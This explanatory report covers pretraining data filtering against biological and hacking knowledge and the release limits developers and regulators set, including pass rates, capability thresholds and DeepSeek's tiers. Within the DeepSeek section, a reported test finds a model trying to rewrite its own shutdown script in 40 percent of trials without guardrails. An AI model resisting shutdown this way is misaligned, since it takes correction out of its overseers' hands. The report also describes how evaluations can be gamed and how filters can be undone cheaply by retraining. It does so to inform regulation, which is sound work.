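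## Filtering out dangerous knowledge and choosing how strictly

Most documents that could teach a model dangerous biology or hacking are genuine papers, textbooks and technical guides rather than planted documents. Doctors and security engineers use them too. A developer that wants to keep such knowledge out of a model therefore has to decide how much useful material to give up when it chooses a cut-off for its filter.

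### How a two-stage filter works

O'Brien and colleagues had to sort about 410 million pretraining documents for *Deep Ignorance*. Running a careful classifier on all of them would have been slow and expensive, so they used a keyword list to pick out the documents worth checking.

The researchers started with about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had selected as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then dropped those unrelated to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that appeared mostly in general biology papers, which left 6,178 terms.

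A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data without further checks, as 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents did. The other 8.42 percent, about 34.5 million documents, can go to a classifier, which is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier scores each part of a document from 0 to 1. If any part scores above the cut-off, the developer removes the whole document.

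Building and running both stages took 0.83 percent of the compute used for training. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

The keyword list is deliberately crude. On labelled test documents it caught 98 percent of the target papers, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were targets. That share is probably much lower in ordinary web text, where such papers are rarer. The researchers did not measure error rates on the real training data because that would have required labelling a very large number of documents.

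### The strong and weak filters compared

The strong filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of those in the final stage of pretraining, when the models trained on 50 billion tokens of specially chosen material. The weak filter differed only in that final stage, where the classifier rechecked the flagged documents and only 4.96 percent of the stage's documents were removed. A third version used both the list and the classifier throughout.

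O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, using 550 billion tokens each time, and gave the models two biology tests. The first was multiple choice, with four answers per question. In the second, the model assigned a likelihood to each answer without seeing the others, which made it harder to guess by comparing them. Random guessing would score 25 percent on either test.

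| Filter | Biology, answers shown together | Biology, answers judged separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 percent | 36.3 percent | 56.1 percent |
| Strong | 35.4 percent | 24.4 percent | 55.5 percent |
| Weak | 34.0 percent | 26.8 percent | 57.9 percent |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3 percent | 25.7 percent | 57.4 percent |

All three filters lowered the second score to about the level of guessing, but on the first test they removed only 42 to 50 percent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

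In the final stage, the strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents as the weak one but brought little added benefit. The model trained on the strongly filtered data scored about two points lower on one biology test and more than one point higher on the other. A developer with a reasonable classifier therefore has good reason to use it.

Anyone who sets a limit on such scores should also specify which questions the test includes. In the original version of the first test, a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had all answered them correctly without seeing the question. The strongly filtered model scored 35.4 percent on the remaining questions and 39.9 percent on the full set, a difference that does not reflect greater knowledge of biology.

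### What the filtered models withstood

The filtered models withstood an unusually long retraining attack of 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier studies of such attacks, none of which went beyond 3,000 steps.

Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back either; their scores on dangerous biology stayed the same. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so they could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

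Circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which filtering cannot do, so the two methods work well together. But no combination tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents full of false biology, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

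### The cost of restoring removed knowledge

Specialised biological models are a harder case because developers usually release them with open weights and they are small enough to retrain cheaply. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of on words. Biologists use them for tasks like predicting how a mutation will change a protein.

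Filtering is already the usual safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins, which made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and only slightly worse with other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. The experiment could not show how much of the lost ability had returned, because nobody knew how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

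Maiwald and colleagues trained models with and without viral proteins in their data, at the same sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest unfiltered model was much better than the smallest at predicting mutations in viral proteins. With filtering, the same increase in size produced only 36 percent of that improvement, but 99 percent of the unfiltered models' improvement on other proteins.

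The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, which restored almost all of the lost performance. Restoring the largest model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and cost $47 to $79, while smaller models cost less.

This study and *Deep Ignorance* involved similar amounts of retraining, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. The heaviest attack on the text models took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and restoring the largest protein model took between 1.4 × 10¹⁹ and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. O'Brien and colleagues call their models resistant because earlier protections failed after a few hundred steps or fewer, while Maiwald and colleagues call filtering fragile because they compare the retraining needed with what an attacker could afford.

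Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one full run of the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 10 hours on an H200, a newer chip, which would cost about $50 at $5 an hour. They conclude that someone could undo the filter for less than $100. This assumes that a run of that length is enough, but a run ten times as long would still cost only about $500.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. The first assumption is realistic for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but more doubtful for text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of papers, and they report that the collection and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar, and dangerous material would be harder to find than the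 harmless stand-in. The cost of data is therefore a better reason to trust a text filter than the cost of computing.

Computing costs may become more important as models grow. The largest protein model had nearly five times as many parameters as the next largest and took three to six times as much compute to restore. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model with 300 billion parameters would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000 to restore. That would deter some individuals but not a well-funded group. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a few models, each of which the researchers trained only once.

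A regulator could ask developers to report this cost. The developer would train a filtered and an unfiltered model of modest size, retrain the filtered one until it matched the other, and report the compute, data and price this took. A large company could afford to train such a pair, since the contract for all the pretraining in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000. The reported price should include collecting the data, because counting only compute would make text filters look weaker than they are.

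### Larger models and finer filters

The size of the effect in Rathi and Radford's experiment depended heavily on how they filtered. A document filter removes an entire article because of a few sentences, while a token filter hides only the relevant words. For example, a token filter could cut two sentences about a disease from a long article on farming and keep the rest. Token filtering produced the 7,000-fold difference in compute, and document filtering produced a difference of only about 30-fold.

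Even their best classifier disagreed with the labels for 11 percent of tokens. To see how much this mattered, they flipped some of its decisions at random. Small increases in the error rate made a good filter much less effective but had less effect on a bad one. A developer with a weak classifier can compensate by lowering the cut-off to remove more text. Larger models can then learn much of the useful material from what is left, although the strictest settings made models worse at everything.

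Filtering may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. A regulator should therefore not assume that the same filter will work even better on a model a thousand times larger.

Anthropic's experiment had a more modest result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At their chosen cut-off, the model's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly.

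The experiment also shows that a high score on a labelled test set is not enough to approve a filter. The researchers compared six classifiers on documents written by a language model. The most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the data, so they scanned everything with a much smaller classifier and tried adding the Claude one as a second check. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. Developers should therefore also train a small model on the filtered data and test what it knows.

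### Why hacking skill is harder to remove

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it had tried to make less useful to hackers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. Anyone can now download the released version from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

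The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 percent, but that would hardly matter to an attacker with many possible targets. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. Further training raised the success rate by 57 percentage points without the cuts and 48 with them, so the removed material accounts for only about a sixth of the gain.

The timing of the cuts may explain part of this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the cuts probably affected only post-training data. The model would still have whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never trained on the removed biology.

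Hacking also seems to depend less on particular facts. The biology questions in *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested precise facts, which a filter can remove if only a few documents contain them. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does, try something and correct its mistakes. Those are ordinary programming skills that Moonshot was working hard to improve. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would probably have ruined the product.

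A hacking task also supplies much of the missing information. A model that attacks a program can usually examine it, run it and see at once whether an attempt worked. The biology test in which filtered models could read a paper's abstract also supplied information, and filtering did not help there either. A model can't get such quick feedback in biology, because somebody has to do the laboratory work.

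These explanations are plausible but untested. A fair comparison would require training two large models from scratch, one without any material on cyberattacks, and testing both on knowledge and on practical tasks. Until someone does this, a regulator should not accept the removal of cyberattack data as proof that a model is safe to release with open weights.

### Choosing the cut-off

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports how much of its final-stage data the same filter removed at two cut-offs. This data had about 89.1 million documents, and the keyword list flagged 8.3 million of them. The classifier removed 4.96 percent of all the documents at a cut-off of 0.0105 and 2.02 percent at a cut-off of 0.5.

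Nobody knows how many of the documents were harmful, so the rest of the example depends on assumptions:

- 500,000 of the documents are harmful.
- The keyword list flags 98 percent of them, as it did in the labelled test.
- The classifier catches 95 percent of the flagged harmful documents at the low cut-off and 70 percent at the high one.
- Three-quarters of the harmless documents it removes are useful biology.

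| | Cut-off 0.0105 | Cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 4.42 million | 1.80 million |
| Harmful documents removed | 465,500 | 343,000 |
| Harmful documents missed | 34,500 | 157,000 |
| Useful biology documents lost | 2.96 million | 1.09 million |

The low cut-off removes 122,500 more harmful documents but also 1.87 million more useful ones, or about 15 useful documents for each extra harmful one. Neither setting removes the 10,000 harmful documents that the keyword list missed, because the classifier never checks them. To reduce that number, the developer would have to lengthen the list or send the classifier documents that contain only one listed term.

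Whether the price is worth paying depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that a document is harmful, *H* the damage from leaving in a harmful document and *B* the loss from removing a useful one. The developer should remove the document if:

p × H > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (H + B)

If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, a cut-off of 0.5 would treat missing a harmful document and losing a useful one as equally bad. A cut-off of 0.0105 would treat missing a harmful document as about 94 times as bad as losing a useful one. The cut-off of 0.939 that Chen and colleagues used would treat losing a useful document as about 15 times as bad as missing a harmful one.

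Anthropic probably did not intend that. Classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, and each classifier has its own scale. O'Brien and colleagues chose a cut-off of 0.0105 because it removed about 5 percent of the final-stage data. A regulator that required "a cut-off of 0.5" would get a strict filter from one developer and a loose one from another. A better rule would limit the share of harmful documents the filter may miss and the share of useful ones it may remove, both measured on labelled documents that the developer has not seen. Errors in the labels would make both measurements less accurate, as they do for the classifiers in pass-rate tests.

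The formula also treats every harmful document as equally important, which is unlikely. If the 34,500 documents that remain at the low cut-off already cover everything in the ones removed, the stricter setting achieves little. If a few hundred rare papers hold the facts that matter, the developer should search for those papers individually. Document counts can't show which case applies, so the developer has to train a model at each setting and compare the models' dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model at the 0.5 setting but left it out of their main tests.

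### Sorting biological data by hazard

Another way to limit the loss is to sort the data by hazard and restrict only the most dangerous part. A tiered rule could leave most biological data open, keep a middle tier out of open-weight models, and allow only vetted researchers to train on the top tier. Maiwald and colleagues discuss a 2026 proposal by Doni Bloomfield and others to secure data on pathogens of concern.

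Their own experiment shows what such tiers might achieve. They sorted viral proteins into nested groups covering all viruses, viruses that infect eukaryotes, viruses that infect humans, and a shorter list of pathogens of concern. The widest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The narrowest filter they tested in training removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

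The narrow filter removed 0.11 percent of the data and the widest removed 4.8 percent, more than 40 times as much. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter increased the error in predicting viral proteins by about 1.6 times as much as the narrow one did, so most of the benefit came from removing a very small part of the data. Widening the filter seemed to help more as models grew, but the researchers did not train a 3-billion-parameter model with the narrow filter.

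Narrow tiers depend on listing the right virus families. When the researchers removed some families from the training data, the models stayed about as good at predicting the others. That protects useful research, but models would also still be able to predict any dangerous family missing from the list. Officials would have to review the list regularly, and developers would have to retrain existing models to apply the changes.

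The greater difficulty is that much of the data is already public. A government can ask developers not to train on published sequences, but it cannot stop someone from downloading them and retraining a filtered model to restore what it lost. Tiers would work better for new data, particularly expensive, unpublished laboratory measurements. Maiwald and colleagues think it may be necessary to control access to dangerous data or to the models, because filtering alone is not a robust safeguard.

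### The cost to medicine and defence

The main objection to strict filters is that the people who protect the public need much of the knowledge the filters remove. Vaccine researchers have to understand how viruses infect people, and security teams test their systems by attacking them. A model without this knowledge is less useful to both groups, while a determined attacker may find another model.

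The documents that O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed support this objection. A random selection of them included research summaries on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and transplant rejection, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics to treat resistant infections. Others had nothing to do with biology, such as a news story about oil prices and an article on a college basketball tournament, which the filter removed apparently because both mentioned the Covid-19 pandemic.

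Average scores can hide this kind of damage. When O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology separately, they left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with the dangerous questions. That was a good technical reason, but a doctor would be most likely to notice a loss in those subjects. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, token filtering slightly reduced ability in biology even though it targeted only medicine.

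Filtering made the largest protein model worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins, most clearly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Better predictions could help researchers anticipate drug resistance. Maiwald and colleagues measured only how well the models handled viral proteins, not how dangerous the models were, so it is unclear how much filtering improved safety.

The benefit of a filter also depends on what other models can do. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the test where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, so an attacker could use V4.1-Flash instead. Moonshot aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models can do, which is reasonable, but filtering by one company achieves little if others do not filter too.

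Developers can reduce the harm to legitimate users by giving trusted users access to the removed knowledge. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. The developer could make the complete model by adding the missing material to the filtered one, instead of training it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the model filtered but letting trusted users connect it to a database of the removed knowledge, which works because filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. Both arrangements suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the developer can check who is using a hosted model.

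The low cost of restoring knowledge also helps legitimate users. A hospital laboratory that needs a protein model that works on viruses can retrain a filtered open-weight model on public data for less than $100 in computing. This would be harder for a university group without machine-learning staff, and for attackers without that expertise. A filter that is cheap to reverse therefore mostly stops people with little technical skill, whatever their intentions.

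A regulator that requires filtering should therefore also limit the damage to legitimate uses. It could require separate scores for virology, infectious disease, drug development and defensive security, and cap how far each may fall below the score of an unfiltered model of the same size. Doctors and security engineers should help write the questions, because a test of only school biology would miss most of the losses that affect them.

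## Setting the limits a finished model must meet before release

Even after a developer has filtered its data carefully, someone must decide whether the finished model is fit for release. A regulator can state the limit as a pass rate on a set of questions, a dangerous capability the model must not have, a comparison with models people can already use, or an estimate of residual risk (the risk that remains after protections). Any of these limits can let through a model that recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use.

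### A pass rate on a set of questions

China's GB/T 45654-2025 requires finished models to have a pass rate of at least 90 percent, but its sampling limits for training data are not requirements. The standard's appendix of reference methods explains how to measure the pass rate and adds two tests of refusals.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
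| Acceptable answers, judged by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The main question bank must cover every language and type of content the service offers. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning "socialist core values" and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China define model-generated content as the model's output before any other processing, so a developer should not be able to reach 90 percent by filtering a bad model's output.

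The refusal tests stop a model from passing by declining every request. Such a model would say almost nothing objectionable, but it would exceed the 5 percent limit on refusals. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a general model cannot pass by avoiding politics. An answer that harms the "national image" still counts as a fault.

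The standard gives no reason for its 90 percent limit. A regulator could calculate a limit from expected use. Suppose a service answers 100 million questions a day, and one in a thousand of them is as provocative as the test questions. A model that just met the 90 percent limit would give 10,000 unacceptable answers a day. A regulator willing to accept 1,000 would have to require 99 percent.

Luck has little effect on the result. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 11 percent of a 2,000-question bank has about a 9 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 questions drawn at random from that bank. At 12 percent, the chance falls to 0.4 percent.

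The choice of questions matters much more, and the developer can write them. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves 870 for the developer to allocate. Suppose a model fails 15 percent of hard questions and 1 percent of easy ones. It would score 85 percent if all the questions were hard, but 91 percent if those 870 were easy. The developer could also make the other 1,130 easy, because the standard doesn't specify how difficult the questions must be.

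A developer can also train the model on the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then testing it again. The reference method does not call for new questions in the final test. Developers must update the bank every month, but an update could be small. A regulator could prevent training on the test by writing its own questions, keeping them secret and retiring them after use.

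As with the data limits, a single pass rate does not show which faults remain. A model that failed all 50 questions on terrorism and no others would score 97.5 percent on the full bank. Even a perfect score would not cover weapons or malware, which are not on the standard's list.

### A capability line

Leading Western developers set capability thresholds for weapons and malware. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, then test whether a model has them. For biological weapons, a tester might ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

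Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published such limits. The table summarises those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Biological weapons | AI research | If a model crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training; a higher line for new weapons | Automating or dramatically speeding up the work of top research teams | The company publishes a report arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
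| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to novices in making a known threat. "Critical": help to experts in making a dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. "Critical": fully automated research | "High" requires safeguards before release; "Critical" also requires them during development |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add expected harm on a severe scale | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of a research team | The company reviews a written safety case before release |

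OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has one for harmful manipulation. The most important difference is what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic used to promise to hold back a model, or stop training it, if the required safeguards were not ready. The 2026 version of its policy relies more on published risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do together.

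These lines use words like "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" rather than numbers, so the company has to decide what test result counts as crossing them. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows how hard that can be. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could have been as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the line, so it released the model with stronger protections.

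The rule handles doubt the right way because it requires the developer to show that a model is below the threshold. If it had required proof that the model was above the threshold, Anthropic could have released the model without the extra protections, given the same result.

A company that wants its model to score below a threshold can test it badly, by giving it too little time, withholding useful tools or using a version that refuses dangerous questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that any policy based on capabilities depends on accurate evaluations. A regulator could require developers to test a version trained not to refuse, and to put at least as much effort into getting the model to perform well as a serious attacker would.

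A company can also change the limit, since it wrote the policy. Regulators can prevent this by setting the limit in law or by requiring companies to test each model against the limit in force when its training began.

### A limit on text prediction

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of capability limit. Developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

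To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each of the *N* tokens before seeing it:

Perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

A developer can calculate the measure with little compute throughout pretraining and forecast it from smaller models, so it knows when a model is approaching the limit. A test of weapons skills gives less warning and needs experts to run it.

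Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

His last and most serious point is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer whose model had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving it that way without ever crossing the limit. Using more computation when running the model would have the same effect.

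A developer can game the measure simply by changing how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose the natural logarithms of the probabilities for a 1,000-character passage add up to −500 for two models. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its L is 2 and its perplexity is 7.4. If the second splits it into 200 longer tokens, its L is 2.5 and its perplexity is 12.2, so it looks weaker even though it predicts the whole passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem, because both models then get 0.5.

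Developers would also have to agree on the text used to measure perplexity. A public text could end up in training data and make a model look better than it is, but outsiders could not check results from a private one. Even if those problems were solved, perplexity would not show which skills a model has. It could help decide when a developer should stop for a fuller review, much as compute thresholds do, but it is a poor test of whether a particular model is safe to release.

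### A comparison with models already available

A developer can ask whether a new model is more dangerous than existing ones instead of defining an intolerable capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek took this approach in a policy summary published on 3 December 2026. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the document had disappeared from the company's website by the next day, so it is uncertain whether the policy still stands.

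DeepSeek compares each model with the strongest open models that anyone can download, and with leading models that people can reach only through a controlled interface. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that the company grades each risk area separately and ignores the model's overall ranking. The areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down the model. Each area gets one of three grades:

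- **L1:** The model is below the strongest open model. DeepSeek can host it and publish its weights after the usual checks.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open model but is below the frontier. DeepSeek must compare its risks with a set of red lines before release.
- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and the company documents it internally.

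At L2, DeepSeek must also apply protections strictly, favouring those that still work after release, and consider releasing the model in phases, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that an internal ethics committee must approve the release of open weights at both L2 and L3.

The five red lines follow a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that each line takes into account where the model runs, who might cause harm and what the model enables them to do.

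Hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek tests a model without its service-level guardrails before publishing the weights, because downstream users could run it without them.

Guardrails can make a large difference to whether a model meets a limit. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. It did so 40 percent of the time without guardrails and 12 percent with them. If a regulator set the limit at 20 percent, DeepSeek could host this model with guardrails but not publish its weights.

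### One model through DeepSeek's tiers

Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model in all four areas. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Strongest open model | Frontier | New model | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 95 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 60 | 75 | 55 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 52 | 53 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 30 | L2 |

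The new model's average is 57, barely above the strongest open model's 56.5 and well below the frontier's 66.75. An overall ranking would not have shown the L3 grade for manipulation. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would need a red-line analysis in three areas, the committee's approval and a documented margin for manipulation.

If the company judged the remaining risk unacceptable, it could pause the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It might train the model to be less manipulative and test it again. A score of 51 would lower the grade to L2, but a two-point change could easily be chance. A regulator using this system would need to specify how large a change must be to count.

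It would also have to specify what the scores measure. 程 describes the grades as comparing risk, but 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes them as comparing capability. 刘 also reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that tends to. A capable model that rarely misuses its abilities could get a lower grade if the scores measured risk rather than capability. For open weights, capability is the safer measure, because users can retrain a model to behave differently.

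The policy sets no number for an adequate margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has not promised to publish its full analysis. The model card (the document published with a model) would summarise the results and give reasons for the release, but outsiders could not check how close the model came to a red line.

A developer can game a comparison by testing rival models more thoroughly than its own. It might spend weeks finding the best prompts for a competitor's model and only a day on its own. It could also choose an obscure but dangerous open model as the reference, or wait for a rival to publish a stronger model. Regulators could reduce the first two problems by naming the reference models and requiring the same test budget for every model.

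### Why a relative limit drifts upwards

Waiting for a rival works because the limit rises whenever someone releases a more dangerous model. If a competitor published an open model that scores 94 on cyberattacks, the cyber grade of DeepSeek's model would fall from L2 to L1, even though it still scores 90. DeepSeek could then publish a model that scores 93, which would also be L1.

Moonshot's hacking test shows how much a limit could move depending on which open model is used for comparison. If Kimi K3, which solved only a third of the tasks, were the strongest open model, K3.1 Pro would be at least L2 for cyberattacks. Compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored slightly higher, K3.1 Pro is only L1.

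The frontier comparison is also flawed because a better closed model can loosen the requirements for an open one. If a closed model raised the frontier for cyberattacks from 95 to 99, an open model that scored 97 would fall from L3 to L2 and no longer need a documented margin. But the closed model's existence does little to reduce the harm from publishing the open one, because nobody can download the closed model and its developer can block misuse or withdraw it.

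DeepSeek's red lines should limit this drift because they do not depend on what rivals release. They help less at L1, where the policy calls for only the usual checks. If the strongest open model has already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker one could be released without a red-line analysis. Applying the red lines to every grade would fix this. The comparison could still determine how much extra testing a model needs, but it could not justify releasing a model that had crossed a line.

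### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm people could do with it, whether or not they could have done it with another model. Its marginal risk is the extra harm its release would cause, given what people can already use. The argument for judging a release only by marginal risk is that if attackers can already download an equally capable model, blocking a second one protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

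This is a good argument about a single release, but small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Suppose existing models create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and a regulator lets each new model add up to 1 in 10,000. Ten developers could then double the risk by each releasing one model within the limit.

The existing model may also be slower than the new one, cost more to run or work badly in an attacker's language, so the new model could still bring in new attackers even if both have the same score.

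Capability lines are meant to be absolute, but companies have left room for arguments about marginal risk here too. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The framework's "High" line for biological weapons is stricter in one respect, because it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that does not move when a rival releases a better model.

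程 reports that DeepSeek's policy calls for its risk estimates to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release. A regulator could use the cumulative figure to limit the total risk from all models, and once developers had reached that limit, stop accepting the argument that a new release adds little risk. It would also have to decide how to divide the allowed risk among companies, because otherwise the first to release would take most of it.

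### An estimate of residual risk

Adding up the risk from several models requires numerical estimates. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed numerical limits on risk from advanced AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). One example limits how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

To apply a limit like this, a regulator has to turn it into a test result. Suppose it will tolerate one extra biological attack every 10,000 years because of a model, or 0.0001 a year. A simple estimate of the extra attacks per year is:

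Extra attacks = A × m × g × r × d

The illustrative values are:

- *A*, the number of attempts each year, is 5.
- *m*, the share of attackers who would use this model, is 0.5.
- *g*, the chance that they get past the guardrails, is 0.1.
- *r*, the chance that the rest of the attack succeeds after the step being tested, is 0.002.
- *d* is how much the model raises the success rate at that step, which a trial with novices can measure.

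Multiplying the first four values gives 0.0005, so *d* can be at most 0.0001 ÷ 0.0005 = 0.2. The model passes if the success rate of novices who use it is at most 20 percentage points higher than that of novices who do not.

If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without guardrails, so *g* becomes 1 and the limit falls to 2 percentage points. Unlike a pass rate, this method gives a clear reason to set a stricter limit for models with open weights.

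The stricter limit is also much harder to test. If a quarter of novices succeed without the model, a trial needs about 85 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 7,500 in each group.

The other inputs are even less certain, because nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack or how many will choose a particular model. If experts agreed only that *A* is between 1 and 50, *m* between 0.2 and 0.8, and *g* between 0.01 and 0.3, the highest estimate of risk would be 6,000 times the lowest. A developer could reach almost any answer it wanted by choosing a favourable value for each input, and could defend every choice.

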